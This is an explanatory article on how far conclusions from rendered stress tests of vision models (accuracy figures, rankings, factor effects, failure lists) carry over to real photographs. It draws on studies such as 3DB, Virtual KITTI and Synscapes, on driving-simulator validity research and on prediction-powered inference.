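# Which conclusions from rendered stress tests transfer to real images

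## What a rendered stress test is and what people conclude from it

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the label "teapot", a box around each pedestrian or, in a robot, the next movement of the arm. Developers usually score the model on photographs kept out of its training. The score covers whatever angles, lighting and backgrounds the photographers captured, and because these vary together, it is hard to tell which caused a given mistake. For example, the only photograph of a teapot from below may also be the only one in bad light.

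In a rendered stress test, a tester shows a model computer-generated images and makes controlled changes to chosen properties of the scene, often one at a time. These properties are called factors. Common ones are pose (how the object sits relative to the camera), lighting, background and object size. The tester can try thousands of camera angles without building a set or moving a camera. But the tester almost always wants to draw conclusions about real images, such as photographs or the view from a camera on a car or robot. Whether a conclusion transfers to those images depends a good deal on which conclusion it is.

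### From a 3D model to a log of predictions

A rendered stress test starts with a 3D model of an object, usually a mesh, which is a surface of small flat polygons with a description of its colour and shine. The tester places the mesh in a scene with surroundings, lights and a virtual camera. A renderer, a program that computes how light would travel from the lights to the surfaces and on to the camera, turns the scene into a flat image. The vision model makes a prediction from the image, and the testing software logs it with the settings that produced the image. The test then repeats with a changed setting, such as the object turned by ten degrees.

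The vision model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during the test, so if two renders get different predictions, the cause is some difference between the renders. Nobody has to label the images, because the tester put the teapot in the scene and already knows what the images show.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library for rendered stress tests, which uses the graphics program Blender as its default renderer. In the first of five steps, the user collects meshes of objects that the model should recognise and environments to put them in. For their experiments, the researchers took some meshes from an existing collection and made others by scanning objects they bought online. They also downloaded 408 panoramic backgrounds, which light the object as well as surround it. Before the stress tests, they checked that the model could recognise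 the meshes at a reasonable rate in simple poses on plain white. Without this check, a low score later might mean only that a mesh was poorly made.

Next, the user defines the search space by choosing "controls", the library's name for changes the model should withstand. Some controls, such as rotation, zoom or a new background, change the scene before rendering, while others, such as blur and noise, change the finished image. Users can also write their own, and the researchers wrote one that fills a mug with a chosen mixture of water, milk and coffee.

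The third step is the search. Ten values for each of five factors already give 100,000 scenes, so a search policy determines which ones the software renders. A grid policy covers every combination of preset values. Other policies could select combinations at random or focus on settings where the model has already failed. Random draws can be used to estimate an average over the chosen range, but a policy that targets failures oversamples them, so the average over its results doesn't measure how often the model fails.

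In the fourth step, the user loads the vision model, which can be a classifier (one label per image) or a detector (boxes around objects). Leclerc and colleagues used ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A coordinating program then sends scenes to many processors, which render them, run the model and return the results. Splitting the work helps because a single image in a complex environment took about 15 seconds to render.

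Finally, a dashboard reads the log files and displays the failures, the results for each object and the averages over all objects and environments. The user can plot accuracy against two controls at once while holding the others fixed. The software can also record which point of the object's surface each pixel shows, so the user can measure the model's accuracy when, for example, the inside of the mug is visible.

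Newer tests apply the same method to models that act. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its simulator varies the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights and whether there are shadows, and moves the camera back, up to twice its original distance. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts visual stress into material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, but it mixes synthesised images with real ones, so it is only partly a rendered test.

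### Two explanations of one failure

Suppose a classifier labels a rendered mug correctly on a kitchen table but incorrectly on a lawn. One explanation is that the model has learned to rely on kitchen backgrounds. A cue is an image feature that the model's output depends on, and a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. If most training photographs of mugs show tables and worktops, the indoor background is a shortcut. The model should then also mislabel a photograph of a mug on a lawn, and the test has found a weakness that applies to real images.

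The rival explanation is that the rendered lawn does not look like grass. Perhaps the blades repeat in a pattern, or the mug casts no proper shadow on them, and this confuses a model that was trained only on photographs. If so, the rendering causes the error, and the model would correctly label a photograph of a real mug on a real lawn.

The log entry would be the same under either explanation. The success on the kitchen table does not show which is right, because the table may be easier to render convincingly than grass. Or both could be true, each accounting for some of the failures. A render without dirt, clutter or camera shake may also be easier than any photograph, so a model could pass on the render and still fail in use. Leclerc and colleagues made it a design principle of their library that its findings should reflect how models behave in the physical world and not "artifacts of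 the simulation itself". They compared the risk to a known problem in robotics, where agents that learn in a simulator exploit its quirks and then fail outside it.

The direct way to settle the matter is to photograph a real mug on a lawn. The auditor cannot do this in a simulation-only audit, which examines a model using renders and no matching real images.

### Five kinds of conclusion

The simplest conclusion to draw from the log is an accuracy figure, such as that the model labels 72% of mugs correctly at this pose. This conclusion transfers if the model gets the same score, within a margin fixed beforehand, on photographs of comparable scenes. The rendering gap is the score on renders minus the score on comparable real images. The scenes need to be comparable because testing rendered mugs on white backgrounds against holiday snapshots of mugs would mix the effect of rendering with the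 effect of everything else that differs.

Often the tester has several models and wants to know which is best. A ranking transfers if the models stand in the same order on photographs as on renders. Since a ranking of ten models contains 45 pairs, it can also transfer in part, and it helps to count by pairs: a preserved pair is two models whose order is the same on renders and on real images, a reversed pair two models whose order is opposite. What endangers a pair is the differential gap, the difference between the rendering gaps of its two models. (The same term covers the difference between one model's gaps under two conditions, such as fog and clear air.)

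A third conclusion is about the direction of a factor's effect, for instance that fog lowers accuracy. It is based on factor sensitivity, the change in a model's score when one factor changes and the rest of the scene stays fixed. The conclusion transfers if the same change in real scenes moves the score in the same direction. A renderer can easily change fog alone, but outdoors fog tends to come with dim light and wet roads, so its effect is hard to isolate in photographs.

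Testers also list the worst poses, or more generally the scenes in which the model failed. Such a list transfers if the model also does worst on photographs of those scenes. The usual measure is predictive value, the share of scenes with a given outcome on renders that have the same outcome when photographed. Leclerc and colleagues split this into positive predictive value, the share of correctly classified renders whose physical counterparts the model also classified correctly, and negative predictive value, the share of misclassified renders whose counterparts it also misclassified. The negative value is the relevant one for finding failures, which may confuse readers used to medical tests, where "positive" means that the test found the problem.

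The most ambitious conclusion is that the model relies on a cue such as background or texture, and hardly on shape. To test this, a tester changes one candidate cue and leaves the others alone. 3DB, for example, lets a tester give a teapot a zebra-skin texture. The conclusion transfers if the model's output depends on the same cue in photographs.

### Where the split between absolute and relative comes from

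These conclusions differ in what they require of a renderer, and the terms for describing the difference come from research on human drivers. Engineers and psychologists had been putting people in driving simulators since the 1960s and needed to know whether the results held on a road. *Driving Simulator Validation Studies* (Blana, 1996) traced the first approach to the problem to Mudd in 1968 and McCormick in 1970. They distinguished physical correspondence, how closely the simulator matches the vehicle, from behavioural correspondence, how closely people's behaviour in the simulator matches their behaviour in the vehicle.

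A second distinction, between absolute and relative validity, developed at the Dutch research institute TNO. *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO* (Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp, 1978) compared driving on a straight motorway in a simulator and in an instrumented car. It reported that the simulator departed from real driving "in an absolute as well as a relative way", especially in lateral control (steering within the lane). *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (Blaauw, 1982) assessed absolute and relative validity separately, with inexperienced and experienced drivers. Speed control did well on both. Lateral control had good relative validity but lacked absolute validity, which Blaauw attributed to drivers not feeling sideways movement in the fixed cabin.

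Absolute validity means that a measurement has the same value in the simulator as on the road. Relative validity, as Blaauw first defined it, means that differences between conditions have the same order and direction in both settings. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) give an extreme example in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*. Drivers who are suddenly blindfolded will brake in both settings, but perhaps not with the same force.

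Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the differences must also match in size. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2015), in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*, noted that several later authors had added this requirement, and adopted it themselves. Blana required only that order and direction match, and called relative validity a qualitative criterion and absolute validity a quantitative one. She also complained that researchers declared their simulators valid in absolute terms without saying how close the numbers had to be, which made the label arbitrary. The same complaint applies to calling an accuracy figure from renders "realistic" without saying how close it must be to the figure from real images.

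The kind of validity a study needs depends on its purpose. Klüver and colleagues point out that relative validity is usually enough for simulator experiments, because most of them compare conditions, but that an engineer setting the threshold at which a driver-assistance system intervenes needs absolute validity. The same simulator can have absolute validity for one task and relative validity for another. The survey *Driving simulator validity* reports that researchers using mid-level simulators generally found absolute validity for route choice and relative validity for speed and lateral control. *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (Wei, Becker and colleagues, 2025) still describes the absolute–relative split as the most common one in its field, and restricts behavioural validity to a specific research question or driving task.

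Relative validity is a weaker requirement than absolute validity, but it can't be assumed for any simulator. Of the 44 comparisons of simulated and real driving in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, about half showed absolute or relative validity and a third produced results that were not valid. More realism did not reliably help, either. Klüver and colleagues cite work on simulators with moving cabins in which sideways motion worked better at 60 to 70% of its true strength than at full strength. That finding may not apply to images, but it is a reason not to take a renderer's photorealism as proof that models will treat its output like photographs.

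In computer vision, Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) reached much the same idea in a different way in *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems*. They took a 1990s method for studying how errors in an algorithm's input become errors in its output, and applied it to the graphics engine. If the virtual materials or lights are unrealistic, the image differs from what a camera would record, and the vision system's output may differ too. They argued that how much this matters "depends on the nature of the conclusions" the experimenter wants to draw, which can range from qualitative to quantitative. It also depends on which image features the vision system uses and how faithfully the graphics reproduces the physics behind them. They used this argument to explain why some researchers had declared synthetic images useful and others useless. For instance, the conclusions were qualitative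 in a study that ranked image features in a virtual city, but quantitative in one that compared average errors.

For a vision model, an absolute claim is about the value of a score, such as "72% accurate at this pose". A relative claim is about a ranking or the direction of an effect, such as "A beats B" or "fog lowers accuracy", and in Blaauw's original sense it leaves the size of the difference open. A list of worst poses can be either kind of claim. "The model does worse from below than from the side" is relative, while "the model fails from below" is absolute. If accuracy on photographs is 85% from below and 95% from the side, the first claim holds there but the second does not. A claim that the model relies on some cue goes beyond both kinds because it is about causes. Accuracy might fall on real lawns just as it fell on rendered ones, and the tester's explanation could still be wrong: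 the real grass might hide the bottom of the mug, with the missing kitchen playing no part.

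## Why accuracy measured on renders does not give accuracy on photographs

Whether an accuracy figure transfers to photographs depends on the rendering gap. For a model *m* and a set of scenes *s*:

gap(*m*, *s*) = score of *m* on renders of *s* − score of *m* on photographs of *s*

A model that labels 72% of rendered mugs correctly and 62% of photographed ones has a gap of +10 points. The gap changes with the model, the object and the renderer, and it can be negative, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

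### One classifier and eight objects

When Leclerc and colleagues checked their meshes on plain white, they set the classifier's accuracy beside its accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs of the same class. These are the results for eight of their sixteen classes:

| Object | Renders | Photographs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% | +34.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% | +24.0 |
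| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% | +23.3 |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% | +14.8 |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% | +13.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% | +11.6 |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% | −28.6 |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% | −66.5 |

The classifier's accuracy on renders of an object differs from its accuracy on photographs of that object by an average of 27 points, even though the averages over all eight objects are close (69% on renders and 66% on photographs). A developer who relied on the renders would conclude that the classifier rarely recognises bowls, but bowls are the easiest of the eight objects in photographs. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so each photograph score has a standard error of 5 to 7 points. Sampling error of that size could explain the difference for hammers but not for bowls.

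These differences are not pure rendering gaps, because the scenes are not comparable: the renders show a single mug on white, and the photographs show many mugs in all sorts of poses and surroundings. If A stands for the rendered scenes and B for the photographed ones, the difference in the table has two parts:

difference = (score on renders of A − score on photographs of A) + (score on photographs of A − score on photographs of B)

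The first bracket is the rendering gap. The second would remain even with a perfect renderer, and it may explain much of the baseball's +34 points, since a ball on plain white is probably easier to recognise than one half hidden in a glove. The scores for the bowl and the mug fell, although one might expect the plain background to help them too. Perhaps the meshes were poor or the objects were unusual examples, or perhaps the classifier relies on kitchen backgrounds to recognise kitchenware. Separating the two brackets would require photographs of the same objects in the same poses on white.

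### Networks trained on photographs, tested on synthetic streets

Larger and more realistic scenes do not remove the gap. *Synscapes* (Wrenninge and Unger, 2018) presents 25,000 synthetic street images, each of a different scene. They were rendered with path tracing, a film-effects technique that simulates how light physically travels through a scene, and include simulated lens scatter and sensor noise. The images are modelled on Cityscapes, a well-known collection of street photographs, so the two sets are more alike in content than 3DB's renders and ImageNet.

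Two networks trained on photographs from Cityscapes scored lower on synthetic images when tested without further training. Their task was semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a class such as road or car. The score for a class is the area where prediction and truth overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and the overall score is the average over 19 classes. The stronger network, DeepLab v3+, scored 78.8% on Cityscapes and 63.6% on the synthetic dataset Synscapes, while FRRN scored 68.3% and 55.9%. DeepLab's score dropped much further on two older synthetic datasets, to 45.8% on images from the game Grand Theft Auto V and 23.9% on Synthia, which was made with a game engine. Its drop from Cityscapes therefore ranged from 15 to 55 points, depending on who made the synthetic images.

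The average again combines very different results for individual classes. DeepLab's score for buses fell from 89.1% to 15.8%, while its score for terrain, such as grass verges, rose from 63.5% to 79.7%.

Wrenninge and Unger write that two opposing effects probably influence scores on synthetic images. Synthetic streets may be simpler than real ones, which should raise scores, but they also look different from the images a network trained only on photographs has learned from, which lowers them. In their tests, this unfamiliarity usually had the larger effect. They could not measure the two effects separately and called for research on how to do so.

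A further experiment supports this explanation. A detector trained on KITTI, a set of driving videos from Germany, had a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.456 on KITTI and 0.206 on Synscapes. After extra training on Synscapes, it scored 0.570 there, so the synthetic cars and pedestrians were not inherently hard to detect. Some of the original drop may have causes other than rendering. KITTI and Cityscapes, both sets of photographs, differ noticeably in contrast and in the number of cars, and a detector trained on one would probably be less accurate on the other.

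In tests of recent systems, scores are still sometimes higher on synthetic scenes and sometimes higher on real ones. *4DCodeBench* (2026) tests AI agents that recreate moving scenes in code, on 100 real and 100 synthetic scenes. Most do worse on the real ones. On a measure based on questions about the scene, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.88 on synthetic scenes and 0.78 on real ones, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.90 and 0.85. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) asked multimodal models which objects two scenes share, and the models generally did worse on scenes from a game engine than on photographs. Neither benchmark matches its real and synthetic scenes one to one, so these differences also have two parts. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026), a drone study, found differences in both directions, though its synthetic images came from image generators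 and not from a renderer.

### The close match in Virtual KITTI

Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) reported a well-known result that seems to contradict this. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, they cloned five KITTI videos in a game engine and found almost the same accuracy on the clones as on the originals. They placed the virtual cars and camera using the recorded positions of the real ones, added trees, buildings and side roads by hand, and positioned the sun by comparing shadows. Each scene took about one person-day. The rendered and real scenes are much more comparable in the resulting dataset, Virtual KITTI, than in 3DB's table or Synscapes.

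The task was multi-object tracking, in which a program finds the cars in each frame and follows each one through the video. The main score, tracking accuracy, subtracts three kinds of mistake, counted over all frames:

tracking accuracy = 1 − (missed cars + false alarms + identity switches) ÷ true cars

The researchers tested two car trackers, both using a detector trained on photographs. The first averaged 81.7% accuracy on the real videos and 82.2% on the rendered clones, and the second averaged 85.9% and 86.0%.

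But they had tuned the trackers to produce a match. A tracker has settings that someone must choose, such as how confident the detector has to be before the tracker accepts a box. For each real video and its clone, Gaidon and colleagues used an optimiser to find one group of settings for both. Leaving aside a normalisation that involves the other tracking metrics, it maximised:

accuracy on the real video + accuracy on the clone − the absolute difference between them

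This sum is always twice the lower of the two accuracies, so raising only the higher one doesn't change it. Suppose one group of settings gives 90% on the real video and 80% on the clone, and another gives 82% on both. The first is more accurate on the real video and reveals a gap of 10 points. But it scores 90 + 80 − 10 = 160, while the second scores 164, so the optimiser selects the second and the results show no gap.

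The match is therefore partly a result of how the settings were chosen. It still has some value, because no settings could produce accuracies above 80% on the clones if the detector could not recognise rendered cars. The experiment shows that under some settings the system does about equally well on the real videos and the clones. An auditor with only renders could not find those settings, because finding them requires the real videos.

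Other measures matched less well. For the first tracker, the average overlap between predicted and labelled boxes was 85.7% on real videos and 78.9% on clones. The share of cars it followed for at least 80% of their time on screen was 73.9% on real videos and 63.9% on clones. Gaidon and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the labels. Human annotators drew boxes on the real videos slightly too large and treated half-hidden cars inconsistently, while software labelled the clones by a fixed rule. If their explanation is right, some of the difference would remain even with perfect rendering.

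Similar accuracies can also result from different mistakes. In the first video, the first tracker's detector found 85.5% of the real cars and 79.5% of the cloned ones, but it raised fewer false alarms on the clone. These differences nearly cancelled out, so tracking accuracy was 73.9% on the real video and 73.1% on the clone.

Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, repeated the comparison with a newer detector and one of the two trackers. They used an updated version of the original clones and new clones with better lighting and materials. In the comparison with the updated clones, average accuracy was 90.1% on both the real videos and the clones. In the comparison with the new clones, it was 91.5% on the real videos and 91.2% on the clones. They claimed only that for every pair "there exists a set" of tracker settings that gives high and similar accuracy on the real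 video and its clone.

Their results also show how much the tracker's settings change the score on real footage. Both comparisons used the same five real videos and the same detector, but different tracker settings. On the first real video, accuracy was 86.3% with the settings chosen for the old clone and 89.9% with those chosen for the new one. This 3.6-point difference is larger than any difference between a real video and its clone in either comparison. In the real video of a forest road, the share of cars that the tracker followed for most of their time on screen rose from 47.1% to 88.2%.

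Cabon and colleagues also ran two existing models on the clones without any such tuning, and the results matched those on real footage less consistently. One model estimates distances from a single camera. In the first scene, its average relative error was 18.7% on real footage and 20.1% on the new clone. In the second, it was 10.8% on real footage and 22.6% on the new clone, so the model did better on the second scene than the first in real footage but worse in the new clones. The older, less realistic clone of the second scene gave an error of 15.7%, which is closer to the real result.

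The other model, which estimates depth from a pair of cameras, had a lower average error on the clones in four of five scenes. But the share of pixels with errors above the allowed margin was higher on the clones in three of the five. The choice of error measure can therefore change whether a model appears more accurate on the clones or on the real images.

### From similar scores to similar causes

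Gaidon and colleagues argued that because the real and cloned videos look alike and the trackers perform similarly on both, "similar causes in the real and virtual worlds are likely to cause similar effects". If so, they could use the clones to measure what happens when the weather or the light changes, which KITTI's mostly sunny videos cannot show.

Matching scores on real and rendered images in one condition are little evidence that a change of condition will affect both scores equally. A tracker could score 82% on both real and rendered sunny streets, then lose 20 points in real fog and 45 in rendered fog. Whether the losses agree depends on how well the software imitates fog, which sunny scenes do not test. Virtual KITTI 2 reports that accuracy on both the old and new rendered copies matched accuracy on the real videos, yet simulated rain lowered it by 30 points in the old copies and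 by about 17 in the new ones. At least one of these figures must be far from the loss in any given kind of real rain.

The five videos also offer some evidence of another kind, because the first tracker's accuracy on the clones closely follows its accuracy on the real videos. The scenes range from a crowded city street to a motorway, and accuracy on the real videos ranges from 72.5% to 93.0%. We would expect the clones to follow this pattern if the same things make a street hard for the tracker in real and rendered video. But the researchers had tuned each pair separately to agree, which accounts for part of the pattern. The evidence would be more convincing if they had chosen one group of settings on other real videos and used it unchanged to compare all five pairs.

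### Repairing the figure with a few real labels

An auditor who can take some photographs need not assume that the gap is small, because it can be measured and removed. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by combining many cheap, possibly biased scores with a few trustworthy ones. For a rendered test, the auditor renders a large number of scenes, picks some at random, and photographs real versions of them. Each prediction scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The estimate of accuracy on photographs is then:

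mean score on all renders + mean of (photograph score − render score) over the pairs

The second term estimates the rendering gap from the pairs, with its sign reversed. It is positive if the renders are harder for the model than the photographs, and negative if they are easier. The estimate is right on average, however unrealistic the renderer, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the scenes in question.

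Suppose a model labels 62% of 10,000 renders correctly, and an auditor photographs 100 of the rendered scenes. The model is right on both the render and the photograph in 54 scenes, wrong on both in 21, right only on the photograph in 17, and right only on the render in 8. Its accuracy on these scenes is therefore (17 − 8) ÷ 100, or 9 points, higher on photographs than on renders, so the corrected estimate of its accuracy on photographs is 62 + 9 = 71%.

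The differences have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so with 100 pairs the standard error of their mean is 50 ÷ √100 = 5 points. The 10,000 renders add almost nothing to that error, because their standard error is half a point. A 95% interval runs from about 61% to 81%. Using 400 pairs would halve its width, whereas a million renders would not noticeably narrow it.

The auditor in this example would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the renders and counting the correct photographs, 71 out of 100. The standard error of that figure is 4.5 points, compared with 5 points for the combined estimate. Adding the renders reduces precision here because the model's result on a render is too weakly correlated with its result on the matching photograph. With this formula, renders help only if the differences within pairs vary less than the photograph scores. If the model had been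 right only on the photograph in 10 scenes and only on the render in 1, the mean difference would still be +9 points. But the standard error would fall to 3.2 points, about the same as for 200 photographs without renders.

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) avoid the loss by multiplying the render scores by a weight between 0 and 1, both in the large set and in the pairs. They choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise. At 0, the estimate uses only the photographs. In the example with 25 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.4, which lowers the standard error to 4.1 points. The renders then add as much precision as about 25 extra photographs would.

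Boyeau and colleagues tested the method on real images, not renders, and supplemented human labels with a classifier's own confidence as a guess at whether it was right. With five classifiers of different sizes on ImageNet, the method's estimates were as precise as if there had been about 50% more labelled photographs. They warn that the guarantees fail if the labelled examples do not represent the data the model will be used on, although they also derive versions that allow for some kinds of mismatch.

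In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to robot simulators. They tested two programs that control a robot arm from camera images. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to build a 3D model of each from a single image. Each analysis combined 60 paired trials with hundreds or thousands of additional simulated trials. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task.

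| Program and test | Real score | Simulated score | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

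A small average gap between simulated and real scores is a poor guide to how much renders can add to real trials. In the last row, the simulated score is only 5 points below the real one, but the simulation did not make the estimate more precise. The robot nearly always succeeded in reality, and its few weaker trials were unrelated to the ones it did poorly on in simulation. The diffusion policy had a slightly larger gap, but its simulated results predicted far better which objects would cause trouble.

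The extra simulated scenes must also come from the same population as the pairs, which is hard to arrange. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from existing collections of 3D models, because no large set of real objects with matching models exists. In the second row of the table, the simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. Nearly all of that difference carries over to the final estimate. This corrects the estimate if the extra objects represent what the robot will meet, but it adds a new error if the score is lower only because their 3D models are worse.

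In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise use a limited number of paired real trials to calibrate simulated scores. They study robot tasks that need precision, such as inserting a peg into a hole, and build the simulated scenes by reconstructing real ones.

An audit that uses any of these methods is no longer simulation-only. The auditor needs the real objects and a way to photograph them in the rendered arrangement. The auditor must also repeat the work for each condition that needs its own figure, because a gap measured in daylight may not hold at night. In the worked example, 100 pairs gave one accuracy figure with a standard error of 5 points. Equally precise figures for 20 separate poses would require 2,000 matched photographs.

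## When a comparison can be right although both scores are wrong

An auditor who needs to know a model's accuracy on photographs has to test it on photographs. But many auditors only need to know which of two models is better, or whether fog lowers accuracy, and these comparisons can be right even when the scores are badly wrong. If a renderer lowers every model's score by 20 points, the model that scores higher on renders also scores higher on photographs.

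### The part of the gap that cancels

By the definition of the rendering gap, a model's score on renders equals its score on photographs plus its gap. Subtracting this equation for model B from the one for model A gives:

(A on renders − B on renders) = (A on photographs − B on photographs) + (gap of A − gap of B)

or, in words:

simulated margin = real margin + differential gap

This is only arithmetic, so it holds for any two models and any renderer. Whatever the two gaps have in common drops out. Here are two invented pairs of models:

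| | Photographs | Renders | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| Model B | 74% | 57% | −17 |
| A minus B | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| Model C | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Model D | 76% | 81% | +5 |
| C minus D | +4 | −3 | −7 |

A and B keep their order on renders, although both score nearly 20 points lower than on real images. A drops only 3 points more than B, which is less than its 6-point lead on real images. C and D switch order, although their scores on renders are much closer to their scores on real images. C loses 2 points and D gains 5, and this 7-point shift is larger than C's 4-point lead on real images.

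The order flips only if the differential gap is in the opposite direction to the real margin and larger than it. A differential gap in the same direction exaggerates the lead.

### What the auditor has to assume

The auditor sees only the simulated margin and wants the real one, so the equation has to run the other way:

real margin = simulated margin − differential gap

If the differential gap is at most *b* points in either direction, the real margin lies within *b* points of the simulated one. The sign of the real margin is certain only if the simulated margin is larger than *b*. With *b* = 4, a simulated lead of 9 points means a real lead between 5 and 13, while a simulated lead of 3 could mean anything from a real lead of 7 to a real deficit of 1.

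The auditor cannot get *b* from renders alone. Render scores of 60% and 57% are compatible with photograph scores of 80% and 74%, and equally with 70% and 79%, because the log doesn't record how the models perform on photographs. More renders would reduce the sampling error of the simulated margin, which the auditor has to allow for in addition to *b*, but would not change *b*. The value has to come from outside the test. It might come from differential gaps measured on earlier models with the same renderer, if the auditor is willing to assume that the new models behave like the old ones.

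Picking the winner from a long list of models by rendered score is riskier than comparing two chosen beforehand. A model can top a list of twenty because it is accurate on real images or because the gap between its rendered and real scores is favourable, and usually both contribute. If all twenty were equally accurate on photographs, the winner would be the model with the most favourable gap.

### Fog, clear air and two views of a teapot

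The same arithmetic applies to one model under two conditions:

change on renders = change on photographs + (gap in fog − gap in clear air)

More of the gap may cancel when the comparison is between two conditions, because the model and the meshes are the same in both. A car with slightly wrong paint, for example, has the same wrong paint in fog. The remaining gap comes from errors in how the renderer draws fog, and from any way fog changes the effect of its other errors. The imaginary tracker loses 20 points in real fog and 45 in rendered fog, a differential gap of −25 points, so the conclusion that fog lowers its accuracy transfers but the size of the drop does not.

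A rendered test can also get the direction of an effect wrong. For example, the distant buildings on a virtual street might look so unrealistic that, in clear air, a detector scores 20 points lower there than on a real street. Rendered fog hides the buildings and shrinks that gap to 8 points. If real fog lowers the detector's accuracy by 5 points, rendered fog changes it by −5 + (20 − 8) = +7 points, so fog appears to help.

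The same comparison can be made between two poses, from below and from the side, instead of fog and clear air. A scan of a teapot standing on a table may miss its underside and leave a smear there. If the model is again 85% accurate on photographs from below and 95% accurate on those from the side, and its gaps are −30 and −5, it scores 55% and 90% on renders. The pose from below is still the worse one, but the drop is 35 points on renders and only 10 on photographs. If the two poses had been only a few points apart on photographs, the smear could have determined which one looked worse on renders.

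### Why a drop in points depends on the starting score

Testers often also ask which of two models is more sensitive to fog. That comparison uses four scores on renders, so it involves four gaps. Measuring sensitivity in percentage points is also a problem, because a model that starts at 5% cannot lose 10 points.

Statisticians often deal with this by working with odds, the number of correct answers for each incorrect one. A model that is 90% accurate has odds of 9 to 1, and one that is 80% accurate has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio:

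log-odds = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, and adding a fixed amount to them multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Going from 90% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4/9, which is a shift of about −0.81 in log-odds. The same shift has quite different effects in points, depending on where the model starts:

| Accuracy before | Odds before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) |
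|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 80% | 10 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 16% | 14 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2.3% | 2.7 |

Suppose two classifiers, E and F, both fall from 90% to 80% accuracy in real fog. On renders without fog, E scores 30% and F scores 5%, because rendering lowers F's accuracy more. If rendered fog then shifts the log-odds of both by the same −0.81, E loses 14 points and F loses fewer than 3. Judged by points lost, F would seem more robust, even though real fog affects both equally.

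Log-odds remove this distortion only if rendering shifts log-odds by a constant amount, which is a further assumption. They are also noisy when accuracy is near zero. With 200 renders per condition, scores of 5% and 2.3% correspond to about ten and five correct answers, too few to tell a real drop from chance. A score of 100%, such as 3DB's for baseballs, has no finite log-odds.

Two scores rank the same way in accuracy and in log-odds, because log-odds rise whenever accuracy does. But an auditor can't use percentage points to compare the sizes of drops between models with different baselines on renders.

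### Reasons to expect a shared gap

Many causes of the rendering gap are in the image. If the mesh of a mug is missing its handle, every model is tested on a mug without one. This would probably lower most scores, perhaps by similar amounts.

The best-known evidence that different models respond alike to a change of images comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on two test sets, one of new images of the kind the model had learned from and one of images that differed in some way. They plotted each model as a point, with one score on each axis. They stretched the axes with the probit transform, which has much the same effect as log-odds, because accuracies must lie between 0 and 100% and so can follow a straight line only over a limited range.

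When each model's score on one test set was plotted against its score on another, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many pairs of test sets. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on a later re-creation of it, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the transformed scores. Models usually scored lower on the unfamiliar images, so the line did not run along the diagonal where both scores are equal. A rising line still keeps every pair of models in the same order, even if the gap between the two scores varies from model to model, because the gap then depends only on how good the model is.

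In one experiment, Miller and colleagues took 39 models trained to estimate the pose of household objects from rendered images and tested them on further renders with altered lighting and textures. A line relating the models' scores on the two test sets accounted for 97.5% of the variation. This is encouraging, but both test sets were rendered, so the experiment doesn't show that a line connects renders with photographs. A close fit over models that range from poor to excellent is also little help in ranking two models a point apart, because their order depends on the small scatter around the line.

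The paper also gives a theoretical model of why such lines appear. In a simplified task with two classes and linear classifiers, the transformed accuracies lie close to a line, and they get closer to it as the number of dimensions in the data increases. The proof requires the direction of the change in the data to be independent of the classifiers. The accuracies can depart from the line if an adversary chooses the change based on the classifiers, or if some classifiers were trained on extra data containing information about the change. This suggests that a ranking of models on rendered images is likely to hold on real images if the renderer's errors are unrelated to the differences between the models.

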